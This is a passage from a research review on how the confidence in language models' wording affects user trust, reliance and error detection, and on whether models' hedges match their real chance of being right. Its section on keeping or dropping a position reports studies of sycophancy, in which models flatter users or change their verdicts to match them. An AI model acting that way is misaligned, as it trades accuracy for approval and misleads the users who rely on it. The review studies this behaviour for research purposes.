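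This finding is a poor reason to give every answer a moderate tone. If medium uncertainty increases trust regardless of accuracy, it also increases trust in wrong answers. Xu and colleagues recommend balanced expressions of uncertainty but put accuracy first, especially when the task is hard or the system is weak.

### Confident reasoning and missed errors

Tone can also affect how closely people read. In *Critical or Compliant?*, each of 800 participants saw an image, a short description of a social situation, and a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound, while the rest left out a necessary step, contradicted itself or included an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and trusted the system, from 1 to 7.

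| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

The confident tone lowered participants' odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with the neutral tone (coefficient −0.49; e^−0.49 ≈ 0.61). The drop was largest where the reasoning left out a step. Tone had no significant effect on agreement or trust.

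The percentages in the table seem to include explanations with sound reasoning, which had no errors to find. The percentages for the three tones average 46%. Participants reported errors in 39.4% of the explanations with omissions, 69.0% of those with contradictions and 66.3% of those with inventions, an average of 58%. Including the 15.5% for sound explanations lowers that average to 48%, much closer to 46%. Some of the drop under confident wording could therefore come from fewer false alarms. Confident wording may make people less willing to report any error, real or imagined, as well as less able to spot one.

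The confident tone led people to miss more errors without raising their trust ratings, but the unchanged ratings are only weak evidence that tone has no effect on trust. On a seven-point scale, participants who missed an error rated their trust at 3.12, compared with 1.99 for those who caught one. But the confident tone lowered the share of people reporting an error by only 6.5 percentage points from the neutral level. Even if missing an error caused the whole 1.13-point difference in trust, the average rating would rise by only 0.065 × 1.13 ≈ 0.07 points. An experiment with 800 people, each giving one rating, would probably not detect a change that small.

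Participants had to say whether the reasoning contained an error before they answered questions about trust, which few chatbot users are prompted to do. They also had their own moral views, and their trust correlated strongly with their agreement with the verdict (0.82). Tone might matter more when readers have no prior opinion, as with a question about tax or medication.

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing the Reasoning* that the format of a system's reasoning made no significant difference, and that people responded more to how reliable the reasoning was. Participants still said they expected indicators of certainty.

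### Labels, percentages and sentences

The largest of these experiments mostly varied labels beside the answer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed a screenshot of one exchange with a chatbot to 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. The user in the screenshot asked how to care for a snake plant, how fast a pushed block accelerates, or what dose of a blood-pressure drug to take. Half the answers were wrong. The wrong physics answer, for instance, multiplied the force by the mass instead of dividing.

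Some participants saw a high- or low-confidence label, the same message in a more prominent bubble, or a percentage (85% or 30%). Others saw source icons alone or no indicator. Only one version changed the answer's wording, and it also added source icons. The confident form of that version began "Plant experts agree on the best care for a snake plant". The doubtful form warned that few sources gave the same instructions and told the user to check.

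Before learning whether an answer was correct, participants rated its accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 if they saw a high-confidence signal and 3.62 if they saw a low-confidence one. Right answers also scored 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so signalling high confidence instead of low raised ratings as much as being right did, though both effects were small. The signal raised ratings of right and wrong answers by about the same amount. Changing the wording did not have a significantly different effect from adding a label or percentage.

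Participants' initial trust was slightly higher with confidence labels or source icons than with percentages. No indicator produced significantly more or less trust than the answer on its own. This comparison could hide real effects because it combines the high- and low-confidence versions of each indicator, whose effects would partly cancel out.

The effects may also be small because people interpret confidence percentages differently, and so don't all respond to them in the same direction. In interviews that Warren and colleagues held with eight AI users, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or faithful to a source. One interviewee believed that a very confident system had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

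After participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust, while correctness had a very large effect (1.9 standard deviations). Trust fell from its earlier level by 0.57 points among people who had seen a high-confidence signal and by 0.41 among those who had seen a low-confidence signal. Warren and colleagues suggest that a confident signal creates an expectation, which an error then breaks. The fall would also be larger if trust had started higher in the high-confidence group.

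A system's certainty may also affect how confident people are in their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low (about 5.9 compared with 5.6 out of 7). This is weaker evidence about wording, because a system may be more certain about questions that people also find easier. Kim and colleagues, who assigned hedges at random, also found that participants were less confident in their final answer when the system had hedged (4.26 compared with 4.42 out of 5 in the first-person group).

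### Why the results differ

Part of the difference comes from the options participants had. In the trivia games, a participant who distrusted a hedged answer could promise to look it up later, without penalty. Kim and colleagues' participants had to answer yes or no. Rejecting the system's "yes" meant choosing "no", and even "I'm not sure, but it seems so" is a reason to prefer "yes". A hedge is likely to change behaviour most when people have an easy alternative to accepting the answer, such as a search or a second opinion.

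People who know a subject can judge an answer by more than its tone. Someone who knows that acceleration is force divided by mass can reject the wrong physics answer however confident it sounds. But confident wording doesn't always have a large effect on people who lack such knowledge. Warren and colleagues' participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, yet the confidence signals moved their ratings by only 0.15 points. Those participants were rating a stranger's conversation and had no decision to make. People who need an answer may pay more attention to how sure it sounds.

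There is little evidence on whether higher stakes change the effect of confident wording. In the screenshot experiment, participants trusted medical answers less than gardening answers, but the effect of high or low confidence on perceived accuracy did not vary significantly with the topic. All the medical answers told the user to consult a professional, which may partly explain the lower trust. More importantly, no participant in these experiments risked their own money or health by believing a confident error. People who do might check answers more, or might be more eager for a definite answer.

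Feedback also affects trust, as it did in Sah and colleagues' weight-guessing task. For answers that users won't check, the initial effect of wording is more relevant.

Results also depend on whether a study measures what people say or what they do. Kim and colleagues' participants said they had used the linked sources for 64 to 72% of questions, depending on the group, but they clicked on a link for only 31 to 35%. Some may have counted reading the link titles. From a survey alone, they would have seemed to check the sources much more than they did. Self-reported trust can still predict differences in behaviour between people, even when a change of wording alters behaviour without measurably changing trust. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li, 2025), people who trusted AI search more also clicked more and spent less time evaluating the results.

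These differences make it unwise to average the experiments into a single effect. Kim and colleagues' setting is the closest match for a developer who wants to know how a new tone will affect users of a medical chatbot. The trivia games are better for comparing the strength of individual phrases.

| Experiment | People and task | What varied | Effect on behaviour or judgement | Effect on reported trust |
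|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 404; eight medical questions | Hedges on half the answers | First-person hedges: agreement down 6 points, accuracy up 9. Impersonal hedges: no significant change overall | Belief in trustworthiness unchanged; less willing to use the system after first-person hedges |
| Zhou and colleagues, *REL-A.I* | 50 per experiment; trivia with hidden answers | Phrase, greeting, other phrases used, subject | Relied on 95% of strengtheners and 10% of hedges | Doubtful system seemed less competent |
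| Rathi and colleagues | 45 bilinguals per language; trivia with hidden answers | Phrase and language | More reliance on all Japanese phrases than on English ones | Not a main measure |
| Xu and colleagues | AI-assisted decisions | High, medium or low uncertainty | Medium did best on all measures | Higher with medium uncertainty |
| *Critical or Compliant?* | 800; one moral judgement each | Hedged, neutral or confident reasoning | Fewer reports of errors with a confident tone (40.5%, against 47.0% for neutral) | No significant change |
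| Warren and colleagues | 5,151; one screenshot each | Confidence and source indicators, one of them in the wording | High confidence raised perceived accuracy by 0.15 points out of 5 | Small differences between indicators, gone after feedback |

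## What changes when a model asks, explores or holds its ground?

A chatbot can keep a question open by asking the user for missing information or by laying out several options. If it commits to an answer and the user objects, it can keep the answer or drop it. With the owner of the broken boiler, the chatbot might ask how long she plans to stay in the house, or give the arguments for repair and replacement without choosing. It might also recommend repair, and she might object, "My neighbour says old boilers are never worth fixing."

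### Asking before answering

*Is That Clear?* tested clarifying questions with 180 people, who used a chatbot for everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip to New York. Each person worked through three of six scenarios. Every scenario had three parts, each combining a fixed requirement with an open preference. In one scenario, the user needs a smart lock installed within a week but may prefer to fit it herself or pay someone to do it. Half the participants answered questions about their preferences on two of the three parts before getting an answer, while the other half got one straight away.

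If the chatbot had asked for a preference, its answer followed the one the person gave. Otherwise, the program picked a preference at random. Each person saw three answers, one that met every requirement and two that each broke one. For instance, a faulty paragraph about the lock respected the person's wish to fit it themselves but mentioned a bracket that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could find the fault by comparing the answer with the list of requirements beside it. The researchers chose this kind of fault after a pilot with 21 people, in which six spotted a broken requirement and only one spotted a factual error.

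| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time reading the answer | 80.7 s | 55.0 s* |
| Time evaluating it | 81.0 s | 60.4 s* |
| Accepted a sound answer unchanged | 61% | 76%* |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52%* |
| Named the fault when requesting changes | 38% | 30% |
| Confidence in using the answer unchanged (0–100) | 61.1 | 68.1* |
| Felt the assistant understood their needs (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4* |
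| Satisfaction (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3* |
| Felt a need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1* |

*Significantly different from the group without questions.

People who had answered the assistant's questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they spent less time on its answers and accepted more faulty ones. They also read sound answers faster, so they weren't quicker only because they found fewer faults. Their general trust in the assistant was not significantly higher, although 81% agreed that being asked had made them trust the final answer more.

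Acceptance rose by about as much for sound answers (15 points) as for faulty ones (13 points). Signal detection theory separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses it to compare AI systems that recommend a verdict with systems that let people explore the evidence. Applied to the acceptance rates here, the two measures are:

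Sensitivity: d′ = z(sound answers accepted) − z(faulty answers accepted)

Criterion: c = −½ × [z(sound answers accepted) + z(faulty answers accepted)]

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. A lower criterion means people accept answers more readily.

No questions: d′ = 0.28 − (−0.28) = 0.56, and c = 0

Two questions: d′ = 0.71 − 0.05 = 0.66, and c = −0.38

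This is a rough estimate because it pools everyone's decisions. It suggests that the questions barely changed how well people distinguished sound answers from faulty ones, but made them more willing to accept both.

Some of that readiness was justified, because the answers suited people better. When the chatbot asked questions, people requested a different option because of personal taste after 11% of answers, compared with 19% when it didn't. For example, someone whose chatbot asked no questions might reject an answer that met every requirement because it told her to fit the lock herself and she wanted an installer. But suiting someone's taste better doesn't justify accepting an answer that fails a requirement, such as a lock that will arrive too late.

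The extra errors were mostly in the parts the chatbot had asked about. In the group that answered questions, people accepted 60% of faulty answers when the fault was in one of those parts and 43% when it was in the other part, close to the 39% accepted by people who answered no questions. People also named the fault less often when the chatbot had asked about that part (23% compared with 37%). For example, being asked who should fit the lock apparently made people less likely to object that the lock would arrive late.

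The researchers' main explanation is grounding, the process by which people in a conversation establish that they understand each other well enough to go on. When someone answers a question and sees the answer reflected in the recommendation, that part of the task feels settled, and checking it seems less worthwhile. This fits the lower need to double-check. It also fits the unchanged trust ratings, since people could feel that this task was being handled well without trusting the assistant more in general.

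Personalisation could explain the same results. The paragraphs on what the chatbot had asked about matched the person's preferences, while the remaining paragraph matched them only by chance. People may read a recommendation less critically if it suits them, whether or not the chatbot asked them anything. The experiment always combined asking with tailoring, so it can't separate their effects. That would require one group whose recommendations were tailored from a saved profile without any questions, and another whose replies had no effect on the recommendation. The researchers think both processes contributed. People who had already thought about the options may also have read faster.

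Participants in the experiment didn't have to live with their choices. The experiment also used good questions, which two researchers chose from 54 candidates. Participants rated the 18 chosen questions about 8 out of 10 for usefulness. Poor questions may not have the same effects. According to *Is That Clear?*, Zou and colleagues (2023) found that good clarifying questions improved people's web searches and poor ones hindered them.

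A developer who measured only satisfaction would see clarifying questions as a success and miss the faulty answers that users let through. The researchers suggest that a system could compensate by checking its own answer more carefully whenever it has asked the user a question.

### Offering options and prompting thought

There is much less evidence about models that lay out several options. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) showed people several responses at once and found no significant effect on how trustworthy, reliable or humanlike they considered the system. In their comments, participants described checking the responses against each other, and some took disagreement between responses as a sign that the model knew more.

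Comparing several responses can catch errors that appear in only some of them. It fails when a model makes the same mistake every time, and may then make people surer of a wrong answer. Ratings of the system don't show whether people chose better after seeing several responses than after seeing one.

A model can also respond to the user's own reasoning instead of making a recommendation. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) compared RecommendAI, an assistant that suggests what to do, with ExtendAI, which gives feedback on the user's written reasoning. One participant said that with ExtendAI he worked through the decision as he would have alone, then reconsidered it if he had missed something significant. Some participants disliked getting specific recommendations immediately because they felt excluded from the decision. Specific suggestions were easier to act on but left people less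 room for their own reasoning. These comments help explain why people might prefer one assistant or the other, but they don't show which leads to better decisions.

There is somewhat better evidence that prompting people to think improves their decisions. *Is That Clear?* cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) and Ma and colleagues (2025) in which designs that encouraged deliberation reduced overreliance, although people rated those designs less favourably. It also cites Danry and colleagues (2023), who found that questions prompting people to reason about an AI's answer made them better at recognising flawed claims.

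Questions can therefore make people more or less careful, probably depending on what the questions draw attention to. "Would you rather fit the lock yourself?" makes the user think about her wishes, while "Will the bracket arrive before your deadline?" makes her think about whether the answer is right. An experiment that used both kinds of question on the same tasks would test this explanation better than comparing separate studies.

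### A ready answer and "I don't know"

Users can also leave a question open by deciding that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people, on how AI advice affects this decision. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

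| Experiment | How advice appeared | Money at stake | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | On request | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | On request | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | On request | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | On request | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | On request | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | Automatically | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | Automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% |

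Access to AI almost eliminated "I don't know" answers in every experiment. It also made people more confident and less accurate. In the second experiment, average confidence without money at stake rose from 30 out of 100 for people working alone to 76 for people with AI, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. People with AI gave fewer correct answers even though they attempted more questions, so the advice must have replaced some answers they would have got right.

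When money was at stake, participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. An answer was therefore worth giving only if it had a better than even chance of being right. In the second experiment, people without AI answered 33% of questions correctly and 46% wrongly, and people with AI answered 17% correctly and 81% wrongly. Over six questions, the average losses were:

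Without AI: 6 × 10 × (0.46 − 0.33) ≈ 8 cents

With AI: 6 × 10 × (0.81 − 0.17) ≈ 38 cents

The stakes made people somewhat more careful. In the second experiment, they asked for advice on 4.9 questions instead of 5.4 and gave more correct answers. In the third, they also declined to answer more often, but people with AI still declined far less often than people without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But participants didn't know that, and may have assumed the assistant was about as good as the ones they normally use. The researchers found that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered all but the hardest question correctly. Following the advice may therefore have been a reasonable decision that turned out badly because of how the experiment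 was designed. No one has tested whether "I don't know" answers disappear to the same extent when the advice is usually right.

The experiments did not vary posture. Nearly all the advice was plain statements such as "the Hounslow Harriers, wears a bright yellow uniform", and each piece of advice gave a single answer. The results therefore don't separate the effects of assertive wording, the lack of alternatives, and having any answer at all. IBM Think, an IBM publication that interviewed Capraro, also notes that the study didn't test uncertainty labels or competing answers and has not yet been peer reviewed.

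Hedged advice might restore some of the missing "I don't know" responses. In *REL-A.I*, people who saw a hedge mostly chose to look the answer up, but they couldn't see the answer the hedge came with. In the film experiments, even a hedged "yellow" would have given people something to write down. The researchers also counted tentative guesses such as "green?" as answers, so they would have missed people who repeated the hedge along with the answer.

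### Keeping or dropping a position

Users tend to like a model that adopts their view. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with users or flatters them at the expense of accuracy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who talked to a sycophantic model trusted its competence and integrity more, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated their trust in an ordinary assistant at 4.26 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 4.41. For a version with an "objective" persona, the ratings were 3.73 and 3.76. The ordinary version's ratings did not differ significantly from those of two deliberately sycophantic personas, possibly because it was already quite sycophantic.

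Flattery can put people off. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) varied whether a model adapted its position to the user's and whether it complimented them. Some participants found the model warm when it recognised their views. But when it changed its position and complimented them, 26 participants expressed scepticism, and one compared it to a "yes man" whom people tend not to take seriously.

Agreement can also make a model less useful. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) had novices solve problems with either a more or a less sycophantic chatbot and tested their beliefs about the subject before and after. The less sycophantic chatbot changed more of their wrong beliefs into neutral or correct ones. None of these four studies isolates the effect of posture as cleanly as an experiment that adds a hedge to a fixed answer, because a model that agrees with a mistaken user also gives her different information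 from one that disagrees.

*AssertBench* (Lee and Chowdhary, 2025) measured how often models keep a verdict when the user takes a side. It gave seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic 2,000 true statements from a fact-checking dataset. Each model saw each statement in two prompts. In the first, the user claimed to know that the statement was correct, and in the second, that it was incorrect. The model had to agree or disagree with the user. A model that judged the statement true both times would agree in the first prompt and disagree in the second, so one that agreed in both had changed its verdict to match the user's.

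The benchmark's main measure, the assertion rate, is the percentage of statements on which the verdict stays the same. It counts statements that the model wrongly calls false both times, so a model could have a perfect assertion rate and never be right. To see what each model says when the user takes no side, Lee and Chowdhary also used a neutral prompt in which the user didn't know whether the statement was true.

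Compared with the neutral prompt, most models became more accurate when the user said the statement was correct and less accurate when the user said it was incorrect. For OpenAI's o3-mini, accuracy rose by over 35% in the first case and fell by nearly 30% in the second. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku was an exception and became more accurate in both cases.

Most models also kept their verdicts more often on statements they had got wrong under the neutral prompt than on those they had got right. Lee and Chowdhary compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know less are more certain. But every statement in the test was true, so every wrong verdict was "false". A simpler explanation may be that the models change "false" verdicts less often than "true" ones, whether or not the verdict is correct. A test that included false statements could distinguish between these explanations.

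A model should not always hold its ground, because what a user says can be evidence. Suppose a model puts the chance that a statement is true at 60%, and a user who is right about such statements 80% of the time says that it is false. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is true becomes:

(0.60 × 0.20) ÷ (0.60 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.80) ≈ 27%

The model should change its verdict. If it had started at 95% confidence, the same objection would lower its confidence only to about 83%, so it should keep its verdict.

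Under the neutral prompt, five of the models had been more confident about the statements on which they later kept their verdict than about those on which they switched. For o3-mini, average confidence was about 89% when it kept its verdict and 71% when it switched. The gap was only three points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and GPT-4o mini had been more confident about the statements on which it switched. A low assertion rate can therefore reflect either reasonable deference or caving in, and the benchmark doesn't measure how reliable the user is.

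*AssertBench* also differs slightly from a conversation in which a user objects to an answer. The user states a view before the model answers, and each prompt starts afresh, so the model never has to defend something it has already said. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are only weak evidence of how often current models give way.

### Reporting views and stating one

Keeping a position matters only if the user wanted one. Someone who asks what economists think about rent control wants a report, while someone who asks the model what it would do wants a commitment. Liu and Ren (2026), in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, tested whether eight models distinguish these requests. They used 104 questions and claims, ranging from disputed policies to textbook facts, and worded the request in five ways:

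- a neutral request for the model's "take"
- a request for mainstream expert opinion
- a request for the model's personal position
- a request to map out the range of opinions
- a statement that the user finds the answer fairly clear-cut, followed by "Do you agree or disagree, and why?"

Two other language models then judged whether each sentence of a response expressed the speaker's own stance or reported facts and other people's views. The response's stance density was the share of sentences labelled as stance, excluding any on which the two models disagreed.

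All eight models took more of a position when asked for their own view than when asked for expert opinion. The average increase in stance density ranged from 0.09 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.55 for Gemma 3 27B, a much smaller model. The increase was 0.38 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a lighter version of Gemini 3.1 Pro. More capable models therefore don't necessarily adapt more to the request. Liu and Ren attribute the differences to how each company trained its models after the initial text prediction stage, although they didn't examine that training.

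Models often took a position without phrases such as "I think". Under the neutral wording, most models used almost no first-person phrases, but their stance density was between 0.27 and 0.48. A user who relies on such phrases to tell opinion from fact would miss many of the opinions.

Asking for the range of opinions suppressed the model's own stance about as much as asking for expert opinion did, so users can fairly easily get an exploratory answer by asking for one. The clear-cut wording had the opposite effect, and for several models it drew out more of a stance than directly asking for their position. Liu and Ren attribute this to the user's confidence, but the wording also asks whether the model agrees, which invites it to take sides. The user never says which answer is clear-cut, so the test doesn't show whether models give in to a confident user.

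The models' overall stance on an item often varied with the wording. Agreement across the neutral, personal and clear-cut versions ranged from 0.22 to 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Moving from a neutral answer to a definite one also lowers the score, so the models didn't necessarily contradict themselves.

The probe had no human labels to check the two judges against and used only one response per prompt. More importantly, 24 of the 104 items were factual questions on which asking for a personal view shouldn't change the answer, and Liu and Ren did not report the shift for those items separately. They warn against treating a higher score as better. A medical system that answers a question about drug interactions with strong personal opinions is worse than one that reports the evidence.

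## Does a model's wording match its chance of being right?

A language model's wording usually doesn't match its chance of being right. Unless told to hedge, a model tends to state its answers plainly whether or not they are likely to be right, and when told to hedge, it often does so in the wrong places. Studies measure the mismatch by turning the wording into a number and comparing it with an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right, so the results depend on how researchers obtain both numbers.

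### Measuring the match

Researchers first estimate the model's internal confidence in an answer, usually from how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. They then score how certain the wording sounds to a reader, from 0 to 1, and compare this score with either the internal confidence or the share of answers that are right.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with plain statements that readers take as 95% certain, and 70 of the answers are right. The wording is overconfident by 25 percentage points. If the model gives the same answer 95% of the time when asked again, its wording matches its internal confidence, but that confidence is too high. If it gives the same answer only 70% of the time, its internal confidence is about right, but the wording overstates it.

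A model's wording is faithful if it matches the model's internal confidence, and calibrated if it matches the model's accuracy. In each row below, 70 of the 100 answers are right.

| Internal confidence | Certainty readers take from the wording | Faithful? | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | Yes | No |
| 95% | 70% | No | Yes |
| 70% | 95% | No | No |
| 70% | 70% | Yes | Yes |

The remedy depends on whether the model's internal confidence matches its accuracy. If that confidence is an accurate 70% but the wording sounds 95% certain, a developer only needs to change the wording. If the confidence and the wording are both at 95% but the model is right less often than that, the wording matches the model's confidence but still misleads the reader.

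Researchers can measure faithfulness without knowing the right answers, and for a single response. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, split a response into its separate claims and calculate:

Faithfulness = 1 − average of |certainty of the wording − internal confidence|

Suppose a model writes, "Nouakchott is the capital of Mauritania, and I think it has about a million residents." If the first claim scores 1.0 for both wording and confidence, and the second scores 0.6 for wording but 0.3 for confidence, the gaps are 0 and 0.3. The average gap is 0.15, so faithfulness is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. A needless hedge lowers the score as much as a missing one.

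### Scoring how certain the wording sounds

To score wording, researchers need to know how certain a phrase such as "I believe" sounds to people. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) had 14 people rate the assertiveness of 800 texts, including newspaper comments, Reddit arguments and scientific writing. On average, one rater's scores correlated at about 0.7 with the group average. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o to predict the ratings, and its mean squared error was less than half that of earlier scorers. When 467 Americans rated a separate set of explanations written by GPT models, their ratings correlated at 0.59 with the fine-tuned model's scores.

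Tao and colleagues built a scorer for hedged answers. They had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, write answers at five levels of confidence, from "He was precisely 20" to outright refusals. Five people rated each of 10,000 such answers from 0 to 100. The researchers then trained a small language model on some of these ratings to predict the average rating of new answers. Its typical error (root mean squared error) was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 when simply asked for a score. The small model also runs on a local machine at almost no cost.

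That accuracy depends partly on which ratings the researchers kept. They discarded any rating more than one standard deviation from the average that reliable raters gave for that level of confidence, which left 12,762 of the 50,000. Some of the discarded ratings came from careless workers, but others may have come from careful people who read the phrase differently. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that both 30% and 70% would be reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple".

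An average can hide a mismatch that affects every reader. If half of readers take "likely" to mean 50% and half take it to mean 90%, the average is 70%, so the word looks perfectly calibrated for answers that are right 70% of the time, even though every reader is off by 20 points. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) therefore represents the confidence a phrase conveys as a distribution instead of a single number. The paper scores a list of common hedges and suggests adapting the scores to particular audiences.

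The choice of scorer can also change a study's conclusions. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) compared scorers with human ratings of 300 hedged answers. The method from Yona's earlier study had a correlation of only 0.21 with the human ratings, while a revised prompt and a different judge model reached 0.67. The earlier study's results for hedged answers are therefore less reliable than its results for answers without hedges.

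### Whether models hedge when they are unsure

Yona and colleagues tested five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Ultra, on factual questions. None of the models hedged when the prompt didn't mention uncertainty. Yet on the harder of the two question sets, even the most confident model averaged about 0.8 in internal confidence.

Yona and colleagues sorted answers into ten groups by the model's internal confidence and gave each group equal weight when averaging faithfulness. A simple average would have given these models high scores, because the faithfulness of an answer that sounds fully certain equals the model's internal confidence in it. A model that never hedges would score 0.9 on questions where its confidence averages 90%. On the adjusted score, a model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5. The five models scored between 0.52 and 0.57.

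The researchers then told the models to hedge when they were uncertain. Most scores barely changed, and the highest was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on one question set. A model that gave every answer in the same half-certain tone would score higher, at 0.75, because its wording would be 0.25 away from its internal confidence on average, yet its hedges would be uninformative. The relationship between wording and confidence is therefore more informative than the score, and Yona and colleagues found only a weak one. The models hedged some answers they were confident in and stated some uncertain ones plainly.

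MetaFaith repeated the test on a larger scale, with 16 models and ten question sets, including mathematics and science. Without an instruction to express uncertainty, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best simple instruction for each question set, they ranged from 0.50 to 0.62. Across question sets and instructions, average certainty of wording rose significantly with average internal confidence in only two of the 16 models. A specially designed prompt did better, improving faithfulness by up to 61%.

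Ghafouri and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. GPT-4 judged whether political statements were true, explained its verdict, and gave a score for its own uncertainty, which the researchers rescaled to match the model's accuracy. The rescaled score had a correlation of 0.3 with the assertiveness of the explanation.

In the explanations that the 467 Americans rated, the correlation was 0.05, effectively zero. But GPT-4o had rewritten each original explanation into a more assertive and a less assertive version. This changed the wording but not GPT-4's certainty, so it would have weakened the correlation even if the original explanations had matched well. Among explanations of medium assertiveness, the correlation was 0.14, which could be due to chance. The correlation of 0.3 in the main dataset is the better estimate for GPT-4's normal writing.

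Even that correlation may be too low. Ghafouri and colleagues checked their certainty score by plotting the predicted probability that a statement was true. If they used the same number in the comparison with assertiveness, a score of 0.03 would mean GPT-4 was nearly sure the statement was false, and a firmly worded explanation would be appropriate. Counting that explanation as overconfident would lower the correlation. The correlation also measures only whether assertiveness rose and fell with certainty, not whether the explanations were too assertive overall.

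### Which internal confidence?

Different ways of estimating a model's internal confidence can give very different results for the same model. Tao and colleagues compared how well four estimates separated right answers from wrong ones for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They used AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

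| Estimate of confidence | SimpleQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Percentage stated by the model | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Probability the model gives to its answer being true | 0.49 | 0.56 |

On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the last estimate was no better than guessing, while agreement among repeated answers worked fairly well. On PopQA, which asks about both famous and obscure subjects, token probabilities worked best. A model's wording may match one of these estimates but not another.

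Researchers' choice of estimate can therefore affect how faithful a model appears. Liu and colleagues found in early experiments that other estimates matched the models' wording poorly, so they used repeated answers in the main study. That choice probably makes the models look more faithful than another estimate would. Producing 20 extra answers to each question also takes a lot of computation.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether methods for matching a model's confidence to its accuracy make its wording more faithful. One method adjusts the model's probabilities (temperature scaling), another has the model state relevant facts and reflect before answering, and a third gives more weight to important words when estimating uncertainty. The first had mixed effects. The other two appeared to reduce faithfulness sharply. GPT-4o mini's score on PopQA fell from 0.57 to 0.21 and 0.13.

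These drops in score are hard to interpret. If answers were spread across all ten confidence groups, even the worst possible wording would score 0.25, because the gap between wording and confidence can't average more than 0.75. Some groups must therefore have been empty to produce scores of 0.21 and 0.13. The two methods may have changed the confidence estimates more than the wording.

The models' ordinary results are better evidence that the two targets differ. For nine of the 16 models, the correlation between faithfulness and the calibration error of their internal confidence was weaker than 0.25. For the four Tulu 3 models, it was between 0.30 and 0.58, so their wording tended to be more faithful where their confidence was a worse guide to accuracy.

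### Whether a hedge keeps its meaning

A model may use hedges differently from people and still use them consistently. If one model always used "perhaps" when it was 90% confident, regular users could learn this, or software could translate the word for them. Liu and Cohan looked for this consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They told the models to use a hedge when uncertain, then calculated the average internal confidence for each hedge on 11 sets of questions. They also calculated an average for plain statements.

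For GPT-5, the average internal confidence that went with a marker such as "probably" predicted the confidence of new sentences with an error of 11 percentage points on the same set of questions and 26 points on a different set. All 13 models had larger errors on a different set. In many of them, the same marker went with higher confidence on sets where the model was more accurate. "Probably" may therefore deserve less trust in an answer about an obscure subject than in one about a familiar subject, even from the same model.

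Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed more stable, with errors of 8 points on the same questions and 12 on different ones. But its average confidence differed little from marker to marker, with a standard deviation only 8% of the mean. If "probably" and "possibly" accompany almost the same confidence, they can't move far apart when the subject changes, and a reader learns little from which one the model uses.

Most of the models ranked their markers in a similar order across question sets. Liu and Cohan found that much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and plain statements. When they removed the plain statements, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, although it didn't fall for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. For most models, then, whether an answer is hedged is more informative than which hedge it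 uses.

Answers with poorly matched wording mostly used the markers that went with the highest average confidence. Liu and Cohan suggest that models use these markers automatically, whatever their confidence in the particular answer, while hedges that go with low confidence are more likely to reflect real uncertainty. If so, a reader has more reason to take "I'm really not sure" at face value than a confident statement. The study covered short answers and discarded sentences with more than one marker, so the pattern may differ in longer explanations.

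### Putting a known probability into words
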